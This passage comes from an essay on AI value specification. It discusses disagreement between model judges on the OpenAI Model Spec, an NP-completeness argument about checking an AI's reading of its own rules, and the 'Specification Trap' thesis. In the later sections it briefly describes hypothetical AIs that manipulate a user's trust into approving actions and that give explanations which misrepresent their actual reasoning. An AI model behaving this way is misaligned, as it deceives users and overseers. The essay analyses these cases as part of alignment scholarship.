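Other problems came from conflicting principles. For example, if a request could help either a researcher or a criminal, answering it may break a safety rule, while refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions. In scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most, all five failed the compliance check 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least.

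These rates come from deliberately difficult scenarios, so everyday requests would probably produce much less disagreement. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. Still, an institution that kept its text but replaced one of these judges with another could expect about a quarter to a third of its verdicts on cases like these to change. Storing a single judge would prevent that, which supports the proposal of Finnveden and colleagues. But the stored judge might have misunderstood the founders from the start, and that misunderstanding would last as long as the judge did.

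### Checking that a reading is consistent

Young (2026) argues in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* that a complete check of an AI's understanding of its own rules is too hard in general for the AI to carry out. The paper's example has three principles, each with two possible meanings. "Be helpful" can mean giving users what they ask for or serving their best interests. "Be honest" can mean not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. "Protect privacy" can mean not sharing data or not recording conversations at all.

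That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings, but two constraints rule out three of them, leaving five. An AI that gives users what they ask for has to keep a record of the conversation. An AI that corrects misconceptions has to put users' best interests first, because a correction may go against what they asked for. In general, n ambiguous terms produce 2ⁿ readings, so each extra term doubles the number to check.

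Young proves that deciding whether any consistent reading exists is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable satisfies a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Young turns each variable into an ambiguous term, its two values into the term's two meanings, and each condition into a constraint on those meanings. A fast method for finding consistent readings would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and no known method does that in every case.

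Young concludes that an AI that answers complex questions in seconds cannot have checked its reading completely. But NP-completeness describes how the hardest cases behave as the number of terms grows without limit. A charter with 30 ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, has about a billion readings, which an ordinary computer can check one by one. Engineers also routinely solve much larger practical versions of the problem, because those are seldom near the worst case. Young's argument also assumes that such problems typically take exponential time in the worst case, which NP-completeness alone does not prove.

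Even an instant solution would not reveal drift, because it would show that a consistent reading exists but not which one the founders intended. The AI can already check any one reading quickly by going through the constraints one at a time. But if a judge gradually moved from giving users what they asked for to serving their best interests, both readings could pass this check.

### Whether prose and formulas fail for the same reasons

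Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that utility functions and verbal constitutions have the same three weaknesses. Facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality conflict, and there is no common scale for comparing them. And a capable AI changes the world, so a fixed statement of values will come to fit the world badly. Solving one problem can also make another worse. For example, designers could avoid needing a common scale by keeping several objectives separate, but that helps less if the objectives change meaning.

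These problems affect some encodings more than others. The gap between facts and values matters most for an AI that learns from people's behaviour, while the drafters of a charter can declare what is forbidden. The lack of a common scale is worst for a utility function, which has to compare every pair of outcomes. The toy rule forbids some acts without ranking them, though several such rules in one charter may still conflict.

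Changes in the world affect values stated in logic, code, mathematics or prose, but in different ways. Spizzirri imagines an AI assistant that gains its user's trust until she approves actions she would once have refused. "Consent" used to mean explicit approval, but now people also have to ask whether the approval was free of manipulation. If programmers had defined Consented as a recorded "yes", the toy rule would still give its usual verdict without warning. Someone reading the word "consent" in a prose charter might at least hesitate.

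Spizzirri also gives the example of an AI whose explanations are clear and convincing but do not match its actual reasoning, so it is transparent in one sense but not in another. This is a serious problem for a stored judge, because most people could read only its explanations.

Spizzirri blames closure, the point at which a specification stops changing in response to what it governs, rather than the act of writing values down. Spizzirri accepts that closed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people supervise, and does not claim to prove that they can never work. Spizzirri prefers an AI whose values keep developing through interaction with others. This may be a sensible way to keep an AI acceptable to the people around it, but it gives up much of what the founders of a long-lived charter want. For example, the British test of "good character" stayed open to revision,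 and the treatment of Nadia's illegal entry changed twice in four years.

A stored judge avoids part of this choice, because its parameters are closed but it can still learn about a new kind of case before deciding it. If someone explained how the assistant had won its user's trust, the judge might conclude that her approval no longer gave her the protection the founders wanted when they required consent. The judge would then be applying the founders' values to a situation they had never considered, and nobody could ask them whether they agreed.
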